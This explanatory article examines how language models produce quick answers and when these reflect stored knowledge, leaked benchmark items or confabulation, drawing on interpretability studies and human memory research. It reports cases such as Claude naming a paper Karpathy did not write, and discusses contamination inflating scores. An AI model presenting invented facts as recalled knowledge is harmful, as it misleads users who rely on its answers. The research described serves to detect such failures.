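# When a language model's instant recall can be trusted, and when it reflects leaked test answers or confabulation

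## What a quick answer from a model is, and what can lie behind it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They answer questions by continuing text. A model can write out intermediate steps before giving its result. This is written reasoning, which most papers call chain of thought. A model can also give its result with nothing written before it, which is a quick answer. For example, a model that is asked "What is the capital of Illinois?" and returns only "Springfield" has given a quick answer.

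Quick answers take little compute, and for simple facts they are often right. But a short, fluent reply can come from a fact that appeared in thousands of training documents, from a test question that leaked into the training data along with its answer, or from a plausible guess. These replies all read alike, which matters to anyone who acts on them. The source also matters to anyone who reads a benchmark score (a benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing models), because the score includes right answers regardless of where they came from.

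### From question to answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still like to take apart, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. The model turns each token of the question into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the last word of a sentence can draw on a name near its start. A feed-forward block then works on each position by itself. Both add their output to what was already there, a step that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write as

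$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers for token *i* after layer *ℓ*, *a* is the contribution from attention, and *m* is the contribution from the feed-forward block. After the top layer, the model converts the list at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, usually a probable one, and adds it to the text. The model then runs through the layers again for the next token.

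The model's weights are the numbers that govern all of this. Training sets them through a very long series of small corrections that make the model better at predicting its training text, and ordinary use leaves them unchanged. The weights don't contain a list of facts to look up, but whatever a model can tell a user about Illinois without a search tool or a document in the prompt has to come from them. Information held this way is the model's stored knowledge.

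When a model writes out its reasoning, every token becomes input to the next pass, so later passes can build on intermediate results. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single pass has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot in general carry out a search or calculation whose length must grow with the problem. In an idealised setting, a model that may write *t* tokens first can simulate any computation of *t* steps. One pass is enough to retrieve a capital city, but it may not be enough to solve a long competition problem in mathematics. If a model answers such a problem correctly without writing out its reasoning, one possible explanation is that it has met the problem before.

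### Why speed means something different in a model

People generally recall correct memories more easily than incorrect ones, so the time they take to answer is a clue to whether they are right. In *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022) showed 56 Swedish speakers a film of a staged assault and interviewed them immediately afterwards and again two weeks later. At both interviews, pauses and hedges such as "I think" predicted which statements were wrong.

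The signal is easy to over-read. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998), in *The Mismeasure of Memory*, gave students 20 trivia questions and timed them. The fastest quarter of each student's answers took about 2.8 seconds on average and the slowest quarter about 10. The students then had to predict which of their answers they would still be able to list later on a blank sheet of paper. They bet on the answers that had come quickly, and in fact they remembered more of the slow ones. An older experiment by Kelley and Lindsay, which Gustafsson and colleagues describe, comes closer to the problem of leaked tests. Some participants saw possible answers to general-knowledge questions beforehand. They later gave those answers faster and with more confidence, whether the answers were right or wrong. (People can also judge that they know something before they have retrieved it, the "feeling of knowing",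 which has a literature of its own.)

Mohammed (2026) points out in *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* that a standard language model applies the same number of layers to every token, so a common word in a predictable sentence takes as much computation as a rare word in an odd one. "Springfield" takes no longer to produce than the name of a town that does not exist. Response time mostly reflects the length of the reply. In the tests in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), it was almost proportional to the number of tokens, and switching on written reasoning could make a model more than ten times slower.

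Some designs vary the amount of computation per token. Mohammed built a model that learns to skip part of the work on easy tokens, which saved 14 to 23% of it on ordinary text, though only in tiny networks of about five million weights. Other designs run the same block of layers repeatedly and can stop early. One of these, in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), matched the quality of eight rounds with an average of 4.94. The time spent on a single token may start to carry information if such designs become common, though it carries none in the standard design.

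The length of written reasoning does vary with difficulty, which makes it a better parallel to human response time. De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that the length of the reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, tracked human response times, with an average correlation of 0.57 between problems of one type and 0.97 between types. Critics objected that reasoning models also write at length about "2 + 2", which looks more like wordiness than effort. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two more models and found correlations between 0.24 and 0.91 within tasks. They also found that length grew with the same features of arithmetic problems that slow people down, which wordiness alone would not easily explain. But a quick answer has no written reasoning to measure, so this signal can't help a reader judge it.

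Researchers therefore work with substitutes. They turn off written reasoning, or instruct the model to give only the answer, and see what it can still do. They record the probability the model assigned to its answer. Or they use a technique called the "logit lens" to find the layer at which the answer first becomes readable. It applies the model's final conversion step to the numbers from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there.

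Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, examined 18 language models layer by layer. Their test items included 42 countries and US states whose largest city is not the capital, such as Illinois, where Chicago is the largest city and Springfield is the capital. A mid-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, favoured the largest city in its middle layers and the capital in later ones. The largest model tested, Llama-3.1 405B, favoured the capital throughout, while the smallest, a version of GPT-2, favoured the largest city throughout. The study also had 56 people type answers to the same questions. Adding measurements from across the layers to the model's final probabilities often improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times. Two studies from 2026 found related patterns. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, some models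 reached a plausible answer in fewer layers when a puzzle about family relations was easier. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, the layer at which a model settled on a word predicted how long people took to read it.

So a model has something like easy and hard retrieval, even though every pass runs through the same number of layers. But an early layer's top prediction is not reliable evidence of an early decision. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one model, Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer came from the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers overturned about 80% of those early candidates. In answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token takes more layers to emerge than the ones after it. An answer that settles early can also be wrong,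 as it was in the small GPT-2 that preferred the big city at every layer.

### How a model recalls a fact

The standard account of recall comes from Geva and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 and a somewhat larger model, GPT-J. In their running example, "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to supply the attribute ("Apple") that fits both the subject (Beats Music) and the relation (being owned by). They traced this process by blocking parts of the computation and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell.

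In the early layers, the feed-forward blocks add a wide range of associated information at the name's last token, "Obama", regardless of which fact the sentence will require. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how such a block can hold facts. The block expands the list of numbers, a filter lets strongly active features through, and a second set of weights adds what training has associated with them. To see what had been added, Geva and colleagues read off the 50 most probable tokens at the name's last position. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Avenger". In the upper-middle layers, close to half of the tokens were words that Wikipedia uses about the subject. Switching off the early feed-forward blocks cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

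Next, the relation moves to the last position in the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. Blocking that route lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%. In these experiments, the information about the name stayed where it was until the next step, though many summaries describe the name as moving in this one.

In the upper layers, attention at the last position then extracts from the enriched name the attribute that the relation specifies. Blocking attention to the name at this stage lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In about 68% of the GPT-2 queries, the final answer was already the top token in the output of at least one attention layer. Before that, it had ranked around 1,000th among the tokens readable at the name, so attention was selecting the answer rather than just passing along a finished one.

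This work was careful, but it tested two old models, and only on sentences that they completed correctly. Where models store facts also differs between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that models based on Qwen store them more in attention than in the feed-forward blocks.

A more serious problem is that a model can complete a sentence correctly without recalling the fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, re-examined the 1,209 sentences that GPT-2 had completed correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on surface cues, and that 365 concerned subjects the model was unlikely to have memorised because they were too obscure. Their example is "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model may complete with "Sweden" either because it has stored her birthplace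 or because it has learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden.

When they separated the cases, the three-step account held up best for exact recall, where cutting attention to the name lowered the probability of the answer by about 80%. For invented people, about whom no model can have stored anything, cutting it made little difference, and the answer seemed to come from late feed-forward blocks at the end of the sentence. A small classifier given only measurements of the model's internals distinguished four cases (exact recall, surface cues, guesswork and ordinary prose) with 72 to 78% accuracy, where chance would give 25%. The origin of an answer therefore leaves traces inside a model, but detecting them requires access to the weights.

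### Robust knowledge, contamination and confabulation

Robust knowledge is stored knowledge that lets a model answer a question correctly however it is worded, and change the answer when the question's meaning changes. A model with robust knowledge of Illinois answers "Springfield" when asked for the capital or for where the state government sits, and "Chicago" when asked for the largest city.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or close variants in a model's training data, so that its score partly measures exposure to them. The plainest form is a test item copied word for word. For example, one question in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, is which fallacy consists in "arguing that a lack of evidence proves something". If the training data included that line and its answer ("Appeal to ignorance"), a model can answer correctly by reproducing them.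 A close variant would be a quiz page with the same question reworded and the options reordered. Training on the same kind of task is a looser form, and people disagree about whether it is cheating or legitimate preparation. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate it with school mathematics problems in the style of the benchmark GSM8K. A model trained on three such problems may have to work out the fourth, whereas one trained on 10,000 may complete the next by following a learned pattern.

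Confabulation is a fluent, confident and false answer presented as if remembered. Most AI papers call it hallucination, and some keep "confabulation" for a narrower class of errors. Saynova and colleagues, for example, put made-up names into sentences and collected, from each of three models, more than 8,000 predictions that stayed stable when the sentences were reworded. A chatbot that presented such a prediction to a user as the person's birthplace would be confabulating.

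Marking answers right or wrong does not distinguish these cases. A leaked answer is usually right, because answer keys usually are. The guess about Astrid Lindgren is also right, and blind guessing on a four-option test gets about a quarter of the answers right. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is a poor measure of reasoning and want evaluators to inspect the written steps. That is sensible for written reasoning, but a quick answer has no steps to inspect, so a tester can vary the question instead.

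A tester can ask whether a quick answer is true and whether it changes only when it should. The second question calls for a perturbation test, in which the tester rewords the prompt without changing its meaning, or changes its meaning while keeping most of the wording, and sees whether the answer changes. This test doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data.

Rewording a question and changing its meaning are both useful tests. Saynova and colleagues counted a prediction as confident if it stayed among the model's top three in at least five rewordings of the sentence. That weeds out many guesses, but the predictions about invented people also passed, because a Swedish-sounding name sounds Swedish in every wording. To detect this reliance on the name, a tester has to change the meaning, for instance by asking about someone with a Swedish-sounding name who was born in Minnesota.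 For leaked test items, changing a number is often revealing. If a problem about 12 apples becomes one about 15 and the model still gives the original answer, it has very probably recalled the item.

An answer can pass every such test and still be false. If a model's training text gave the wrong birthplace for a minor painter, the model may repeat the error however the question is worded, and change its answer correctly when asked about another painter. Someone still has to check the answer against an outside source.

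## The game-show experiments: how people sense that they know

People can often tell that they know something before they can recall it. For example, someone may be unable to recall an actor's name but be sure they would recognise it on a list. Psychologists call this judgement the feeling of knowing, and have studied what it is based on for about sixty years. The question matters for language models too, because a model that could tell in advance whether it had an answer could decline to guess.

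The standard experiment comes from Hart's *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (1965). People try to recall the answers to questions. When they fail, they say whether they would recognise the answer if they saw it, and later they take a recognition test. Hart ran the experiment twice, with 22 and 16 people, and called the feeling of knowing a "relatively accurate indicator" of what was in memory. It predicted both the answers people later recognised and the ones they missed.

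In a later experiment of this kind, reported in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) gave 36 psychology students in Israel 95 general-knowledge questions and asked them to rate their chance of picking the right answer out of four. On questions they had left blank, they later picked correctly 64% of the time after a high rating and 44% after a low one, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The feeling of knowing was therefore informative but coarse. The students recognised many answers they had doubted, and where they gave high ratings, they had expected to get 92% right.

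Hart explained the feeling with an internal monitor that checks whether an item is in memory before any search begins. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to a computer disk's directory, which shows whether a file exists before anyone opens it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned. But it would also make the feeling accurate almost by definition, so it is hard to explain why the feeling is sometimes wrong.

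### Retrieve or calculate

Lynne Reder, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know whether people use this kind of feeling to decide how to answer a question. Someone asked for 23 × 27, for example, can try to remember the product or work it out. According to *Factors that Affect Strategy Selection in Question Answering*, the accepted view before Reder's work was that people search their memory first, then calculate or infer the answer if the search fails.

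In 1987 Reder asked people general-knowledge questions and had them decide very quickly whether they could answer, much as game-show contestants press a buzzer before they have the answer. *Knowing we know before we know* (Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber, 2009) reports that people made this decision much faster than they could begin saying the answer. The time to decide and the time to answer afterwards added up to the time people took when they simply answered, which suggests that the decision is a normal first step in answering a question.

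Reder could also mislead people about whether they knew an answer. Before the quiz, participants rated how common various words were, and some of those words later appeared in the questions. Seeing the words beforehand made people more inclined to think they knew the answers, but no better at recalling or recognising them.

The feeling in these experiments differs somewhat from the one Hart studied. Hart's participants had already searched their memory and failed, whereas Reder's had barely begun to search. Paynter and colleagues acknowledge that using one name for both feelings may have caused confusion.

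An experimenter who uses general-knowledge questions can't know how often a person has met a question or its answer before. With two-digit arithmetic, almost all of that exposure happens in the laboratory. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, therefore trained people on problems such as 23 × 27, repeating some often and others rarely.

*To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) describes how the task worked. A problem appeared, and the participant had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer and calculating it. Participants who chose to calculate had 20 seconds, while those who chose to retrieve had 1.4 seconds to start answering, too little time to work out a two-digit product. A correct retrieval within the time limits earned far more than a correct calculation, because otherwise people would always have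 calculated to be safe. In the 1997 experiment, which used nearly the same method, a correct answer that met the deadlines earned 50 points if retrieved and 5 if calculated. A correct answer that missed either deadline earned 1 point, and a thousand points were worth a dollar.

Reder and Ritter's first experiment mixed multiplication with addition, and many people always chose to retrieve the sums and then quickly added them up. The second experiment replaced addition with an invented operation called "sharp". In the version that Schunn and colleagues used, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the digits of two numbers, and

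$$ab \;\#\; cd = 3(a+c)(b+d) \bmod 100$$

where "mod 100" means keeping only the last two digits. So 23 # 14 is 3 × 3 × 7, or 63. In the 1997 task the same rule about digits applied to multiplication, so that 23 × 14, which is 322, had the answer 22.

People generally chose well. When they chose to retrieve, they could usually produce the answer in time, and when they chose to calculate, they usually could not have retrieved it. The second experiment mixed a few altered problems into some 200 trials on 18 practised ones. These kept the two numbers of a practised problem but changed the operator, so someone who had seen 23 × 14 many times might now see 23 # 14. But people chose to retrieve the answers to these altered problems just as often as the practised ones, although they had never learned them.

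The feeling persisted on these problems because the numbers still looked familiar. An early glimpse of the right answer can't explain this, since people had no answer stored in memory. Across the two experiments, the number of times people had seen the parts of a problem predicted their choices better than their knowledge of the answer did.

This conclusion could be wrong if people mistook 23 # 14 for 23 × 14 and started to recall the old answer. The feeling would then depend on access to an answer, though a wrong one. Schunn and colleagues designed their experiment to rule this out. They recruited 25 people and analysed the choices of 20. On a quarter of the trials, participants saw problems that they rarely got to answer, because the screen went blank as soon as they had chosen on an average of five of every seven showings. These problems became familiar, but participants had little chance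 to learn the answers. They knew the answers to about 10% of these problems, compared with 26% of the ordinary ones.

They grew more willing to choose retrieval anyway. Once the researchers accounted for the total time each person had spent looking at a problem, whether people usually answered that problem made no detectable difference to their choices. The number of times people had judged a problem helped predict whether they would choose retrieval, but not how fast they could answer. That counts against the idea that each judgement gave people a little practice at finding the answer. The sample was small, and people did occasionally answer these problems, but an early glimpse of an answer does not easily explain the result.

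### How familiarity could produce the feeling

Schunn and colleagues also built a computer model of the decision. It's a network in which each number, operator and whole problem is a node. The resting activation of a node, *B*, depends on how often and how recently the person has met it:

$$B = c\sum_i t_i^{-d}$$

Here *tᵢ* is the time since the *i*-th exposure, and *c* and *d* are constants. Each exposure adds something, and its contribution fades quickly at first and then slowly. When a problem appears, its numbers and its operator become active and pass activation to every problem they are linked to. The extra activation that a problem *r* receives is

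$$\Delta A_r = \sum_s A_s \frac{S_{s,r}}{\sum_i S_{s,i}}$$

where *A_s* is the activation of one part *s*, and *S_{s,r}* is the strength of the link from that part to the problem. The fraction divides each part's activation among all its links. In the 1997 experiment a number appeared in only two problems, so it passed a lot of activation to each. The multiplication sign appeared in half of all the problems and passed very little to any one of them. That is why changing the operator barely alters the feeling.

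The most active problem node then determines the choice. The probability of choosing retrieval is

$$P = N\!\left[\frac{A - T}{\sigma}\right]$$

where *A* is that node's activation, *T* is the person's own threshold, *σ* is a fixed spread, and *N* is the area under a normal curve up to that value. The answer to the problem plays no part in this decision. Its node comes into play only when the person actually tries to retrieve it.

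The model accounted for 85% of the variance in people's choices in the 1992 experiment, and for 82% on the problems with changed operators. Some of that fit came from giving each person a separate threshold. When the researchers shuffled the model's predictions within each person's trials, the shuffled predictions still accounted for 54%. The newer experiment was a stronger test, in which the researchers kept the general settings and adjusted only those specific to each person. The model then accounted for 69% of the variance overall, and 49% on the problems people rarely answered.

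Paynter and colleagues repeated the arithmetic task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. They recruited 35 people and could use 19 in the main comparison. When people chose retrieval and answered correctly, their brain activity differed from that on calculation trials 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared. Earlier research links familiarity to activity at about 300 to 500 milliseconds and fuller recollection to activity at 400 to 800, so a signal this early fits familiarity better. The timing supports Reder's account, but there were too few problems with changed operators to analyse in the recordings, so the study could not repeat the account's most important test.

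### Familiar questions and half-remembered answers

Reder's explanation, known as the cue-familiarity account, is that people feel they know an answer because the cue is familiar. The cue is whatever prompts the memory, such as a question or the first word of a pair.

The best support comes from experiments that strengthen the cue and the answer separately. In a 1992 study, *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe taught people pairs of words. Generating the second word instead of reading it improved participants' recall but didn't change their feeling of knowing. Rating the first word for pleasantness beforehand raised that feeling without improving recall. The results for general-knowledge questions were less consistent, and in one experiment exposure to the answer also raised the feeling of knowing.

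In a similar 1993 experiment by Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim, people learned two lists of word pairs, one after the other. When the second list reused the first word of each pair, people had a stronger feeling of knowing for answers they couldn't recall. Reusing the second word, which was the answer, had no such effect.

Koriat's rival explanation, the accessibility account, is that the feeling of knowing depends on what comes to mind when people search their memory. Even a failed search can bring up fragments, such as a first letter, a similar name or the place where the person last heard the answer. In this account, the more fragments come to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling. People can't directly check whether the fragments are right, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too.

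Koriat tested this in 1993 on 30 students, using meaningless strings of four consonants. The students saw a string for one second, then named the colours of printed words for about 18 seconds, which kept them from rehearsing it. They then reported as many letters as they could, rated their chance of recognising the string, and tried to pick it out from eight options. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing if any letter was wrong, which discouraged guessing.

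| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average feeling of knowing (0 to 100) | Strings recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0 |

The feeling rose steadily with the number of letters students reported, even when the extra letters were wrong. Koriat compared cases with the same number of correct letters, and in 19 of 20 comparisons more wrong letters went with a stronger feeling. Recognition usually got worse with more wrong letters. Twice, students reported four letters that were all wrong and gave ratings averaging 90. In both cases, they had perfectly recalled the string from the previous trial.

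The experiment also explains why a signal that counts right and wrong letters alike usually works. About 89% of the letters that students reported were correct, and the number of letters predicted recognition about as well as the students' own ratings did. When most of what comes to mind is right, the amount is a good guide to what a person knows, so no monitor needs to inspect the stored string.

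### Combining the two accounts

Familiarity and accessibility are hard to separate, because a familiar question also tends to bring more to mind. In one of the 1993 experiments by Metcalfe and colleagues, repeating the cues also led people to give more answers, both right and wrong. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, proposed that familiarity acts first. People hardly search their memory unless the question seems familiar, and when they do search, what they find strengthens their feeling of knowing.

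The idea came from two questions about American universities. When Koriat asked Israeli students which state Yale is in, 42% answered, naming nine different states, but none gave the correct answer, Connecticut. Students who gave no answer still put their chance of recognising the right state at 45%, but only 8% recognised it. Another group was asked where the College of William and Mary is. Nobody answered, and people correctly felt that they didn't know. Both questions had the same American states as possible answers, but only Yale's name was familiar enough to start a search.

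To test the idea, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote questions in sets of four. One set asked who composed *Swan Lake* and who choreographed it, then asked the same about *The Legend of Joseph*, a much less familiar ballet. People can name more composers than choreographers, so a question about a composer should bring more candidates to mind. The accessibility account predicts that the extra candidates will make people more sure of finding the right one, although logically a longer list ought to make them less sure.

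Forty students each answered 36 such questions. Their ratings averaged 49 for familiar subjects and 33 for unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 25 meant pure guessing. A larger pool of possible answers also raised the ratings, but mostly when the subject was familiar. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain this effect. Questions with larger pools were somewhat easier, but the difference was at least as large for unfamiliar subjects, where the pool mattered much less.

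In a follow-up, the same pattern appeared when people delayed their ratings but not when they gave them immediately, as expected if familiarity acts first. The combined account also explains the earlier disagreement, since Reder gave people less than a second while Koriat let them search. These experiments on human memory don't establish that a language model has either signal, though researchers have since found features inside one model that respond to names it recognises.

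### When the feeling points the wrong way

If the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind, it should mislead people when most of what comes to mind is wrong. Koriat's 1995 experiments tested this with "deceptive" questions, which draw more wrong answers than right ones. One was "Who was the first Roman emperor?" Fourteen of the 36 students answered it, and none said Augustus. Only six students answered when asked for Bob Dylan's original surname, but all six correctly said Zimmerman. The number of people who answer a question can therefore vary independently of the share of their answers that are right.

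Koriat sorted the questions by whether most of the answers given were right or wrong. On the 52 questions with mostly right answers, higher ratings went with better recognition for all 36 students. On the 37 deceptive questions, which drew mostly wrong answers, the ratings did not predict recognition. When students felt surest about a deceptive question, they put their chance of recognising the answer at 94.3% on average but succeeded 30.5% of the time, little better than guessing.

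In a second, faster experiment, thirty students heard each question read aloud and had five seconds to rate their chance of choosing correctly between two answers, without deliberately searching for the answer. Koriat matched the deceptive questions with ordinary ones that had drawn about as many answers in the first experiment. Apart from the few questions they answered on the spot, students gave the two kinds almost identical ratings, 76.4% for the deceptive questions and 76.1% for the ordinary ones. But they later recognised the right answer to only 44% of the deceptive questions, compared with 73% of the ordinary ones. On the deceptive questions, 24 of the 30 students did worse where they had given higher ratings.

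Koriat took this as evidence that even a quick feeling draws on what comes to mind, and not just on how familiar the question looks. Five seconds is a long time beside Reder's 850 milliseconds, though, and leaves room for some searching. Koriat also went looking for deceptive questions, so the experiments don't show how often people meet them in ordinary life. (The Moses illusion, in which people miss a wrong name in a familiar question, is a related trap.)

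The same problem affects confidence in answers people have already given. In a 1976 study, Koriat asked people to match words with their translations from unrelated foreign languages. Confidence was higher for correct answers on items that most people got right, but higher for wrong answers on items that most people got wrong. Koriat extended this to general-knowledge questions in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008) and concluded that confidence tracks the answer most people give. Confidence seems to track the truth because the most common answer is usually correct.

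Ease of retrieval helps explain how a person's confidence could follow the majority's answer without the person knowing what others answered. An answer that comes easily to most people probably comes easily to any one of them. In the 1995 experiment, students gave average ratings of 95 when they had written a correct answer, 84 when they had written a wrong one, and 59 when they had left a blank, so they had some sense of which answers were right. Koriat suggests this was because right answers tend to come to mind more easily.

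But an answer can come to mind easily because of recent exposure as well as knowledge. *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing* (Kelley and Lindsay, 1993) showed this in experiments where people saw answers beforehand. People could quickly and confidently give even a wrong answer they had seen if it was related to the question. For example, someone who had recently read "Hickok" might give it as Buffalo Bill's surname, which is Cody.

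These studies measured response times, ratings and the effects of recent exposure only in people. Koriat's explanation of why the feeling is usually accurate is more general, because it doesn't depend on how memory works. Any signal that measures how much comes to mind will look reliable on a test where most of what comes to mind is true, and unreliable on a test of common misconceptions. If a language model has such a signal, a good score on ordinary trivia won't show that it can detect its own errors.

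### When fast expert judgement is sound

Some people make fast judgements that deserve trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where they disagreed and agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition.

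An expert's intuition is sound only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert has learned those regularities through long practice with good feedback. Chess meets both conditions, since the same patterns recur and bad moves get punished. Long-range political forecasting meets neither very well, because events are hard to predict and feedback comes years later, if at all. An expert can also have sound intuitions about one part of a job and poor ones about another.

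Kahneman and Klein warn against using confidence as a substitute for these conditions, since people can feel just as sure without them. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Robin Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing between patients, and so made the predictions come true by spreading the disease.

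These conditions come from research on people, so applying them to a language model is an analogy, though a useful one. The capital of a large country is regular in the relevant sense, because many texts give the same answer and training corrects the model many times. An obscure painter's birthday can't be worked out from other painters' birthdays, and it may have appeared in the training text once or never. The feedback also differs, because a fire commander sees whether the fire went out, while training to predict text corrects a model only against what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true.

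### Clinical confabulation

Some people with brain damage describe events that never happened, without meaning to deceive anyone. Neurologists call this confabulation, and the neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch has called it "honest lying". One of his patients said he had been married for about four months, when he had been married for more than thirty years. The patient also said, correctly, that he had four children and that the eldest was 32. When the interviewer asked how this was possible after four months of marriage, he saw the problem and said the children were adopted.

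The patient got his children's ages right and could see that his two statements didn't fit together, so his memory had not simply gone blank. The process that should have rejected "four months" as soon as it came to mind seems to have failed. Moscovitch distinguishes bringing a memory to mind from checking it. Some of the checking is slow and deliberate, as when someone works out that a date can't be right. An earlier check is more like an intuition, a rapid sense of whether a memory is right for the question.

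Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues examined this early check in *Mechanisms of Spontaneous Confabulations* (2006). They compared people who confabulated after a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, a blood vessel near the front of the brain, with people who had the same injury but did not confabulate. They linked confabulation to a failure of the early check and to damage in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. They also argued that confusion about when things happened was not enough on its own to produce confabulation, contrary to a competing explanation that patients confabulate because this confusion leads them to treat old memories as current.

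This early check applies to a memory that has already surfaced, whereas the feeling of knowing is a sense of whether memory holds an answer, and can arise before anything specific comes to mind. So a person could be good at sensing which questions they can answer and still accept the wrong memory when it comes.

The evidence about frontal damage applies only to people. AI researchers borrowed the word "confabulation" because the outputs look alike, but that resemblance alone doesn't show that a language model contains a check of this kind. A model that invents a birthplace has no injury to explain the error. To find out whether it has such a check, researchers have to take measurements inside the model, starting with how it responds to a name that is common in its training data and to an invented one.

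## Michael Jordan, Michael Batkin and Andrej Karpathy: how a model recognises a name

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for a one-word answer to which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball". When asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name no famous athlete has, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens inside the model between the name and the reply.

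The apology needs more explaining than a wrong answer would, because a language model first learns to predict text, and a sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" nearly always continues with a sport. When the researchers gave Claude that sentence without the usual chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". In a later stage of training, called fine-tuning, developers teach the model to act as an assistant and to decline when it lacks information. The first word of the fine-tuned model's reply is already either a sport or the start of an apology, so some process in the model must distinguish Michael Jordan from Michael Batkin before the reply begins.

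### Features and attribution graphs

Individual neurons in a model are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated computations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate Claude's feed-forward blocks. It has 30 million units, which they call features, and only a few are active at a time. Many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the word "rabbit", and the researchers label each one by reading passages that activate it.

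An attribution graph is a diagram of how the model arrived at one token. Its nodes are active features, and its arrows show how strongly each feature raised or lowered another feature or the token's probability. The graph describes the imitation of Claude, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers turn features up or down in the original model and see whether the reply changes as the graph predicts. They got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

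### Declining by default

In the graph for Michael Batkin, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards "I apologize". The "can't answer" features are also active in other dialogues where the assistant lacks information or questions the user's premise.

Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant directly activate the "can't answer" features, so the model seems to decline by default. A group of "unknown name" features also activates them. This group responds to the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and to a general feature for first names, which suggests that the model also treats a name as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

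When the prompt mentions Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The answer itself, "basketball", comes from a separate pathway that starts from the Jordan features, not from the known-answer features. A general tendency to name a sport after the word "sport" also helps somewhat.

The interventions mostly supported this. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they turned the same features down for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But turning up the unknown-name features did not make it decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their levels on the original prompts, and took this as a sign that they had found only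 part of the mechanism.

### The paper Karpathy did not write

The same circuit can produce a confabulation without anyone tampering with it. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not co-write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Claude apologised and replied that it could not confidently name one.

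None of the known-answer features was active for Batson, and when the researchers turned them on, the model invented a paper. For Karpathy, several of the features that had responded to Jordan were active, though more weakly. When the researchers substantially suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and the model eventually declined to answer.

Claude recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off its default refusal but did not supply a paper title. The model then produced a title that suited a deep-learning researcher. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes this as a "misfire" of the known-answer circuit.

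Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about calling any of this self-knowledge. The circuit may only estimate what the model has probably learned about a person from how familiar the name is. This estimate will often be right, because text that mentions a person often also states facts about them. It will be least reliable for people like Karpathy, whose names are common in the training text even though the particular fact a user wants is not.

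### Known and unknown names in Gemma

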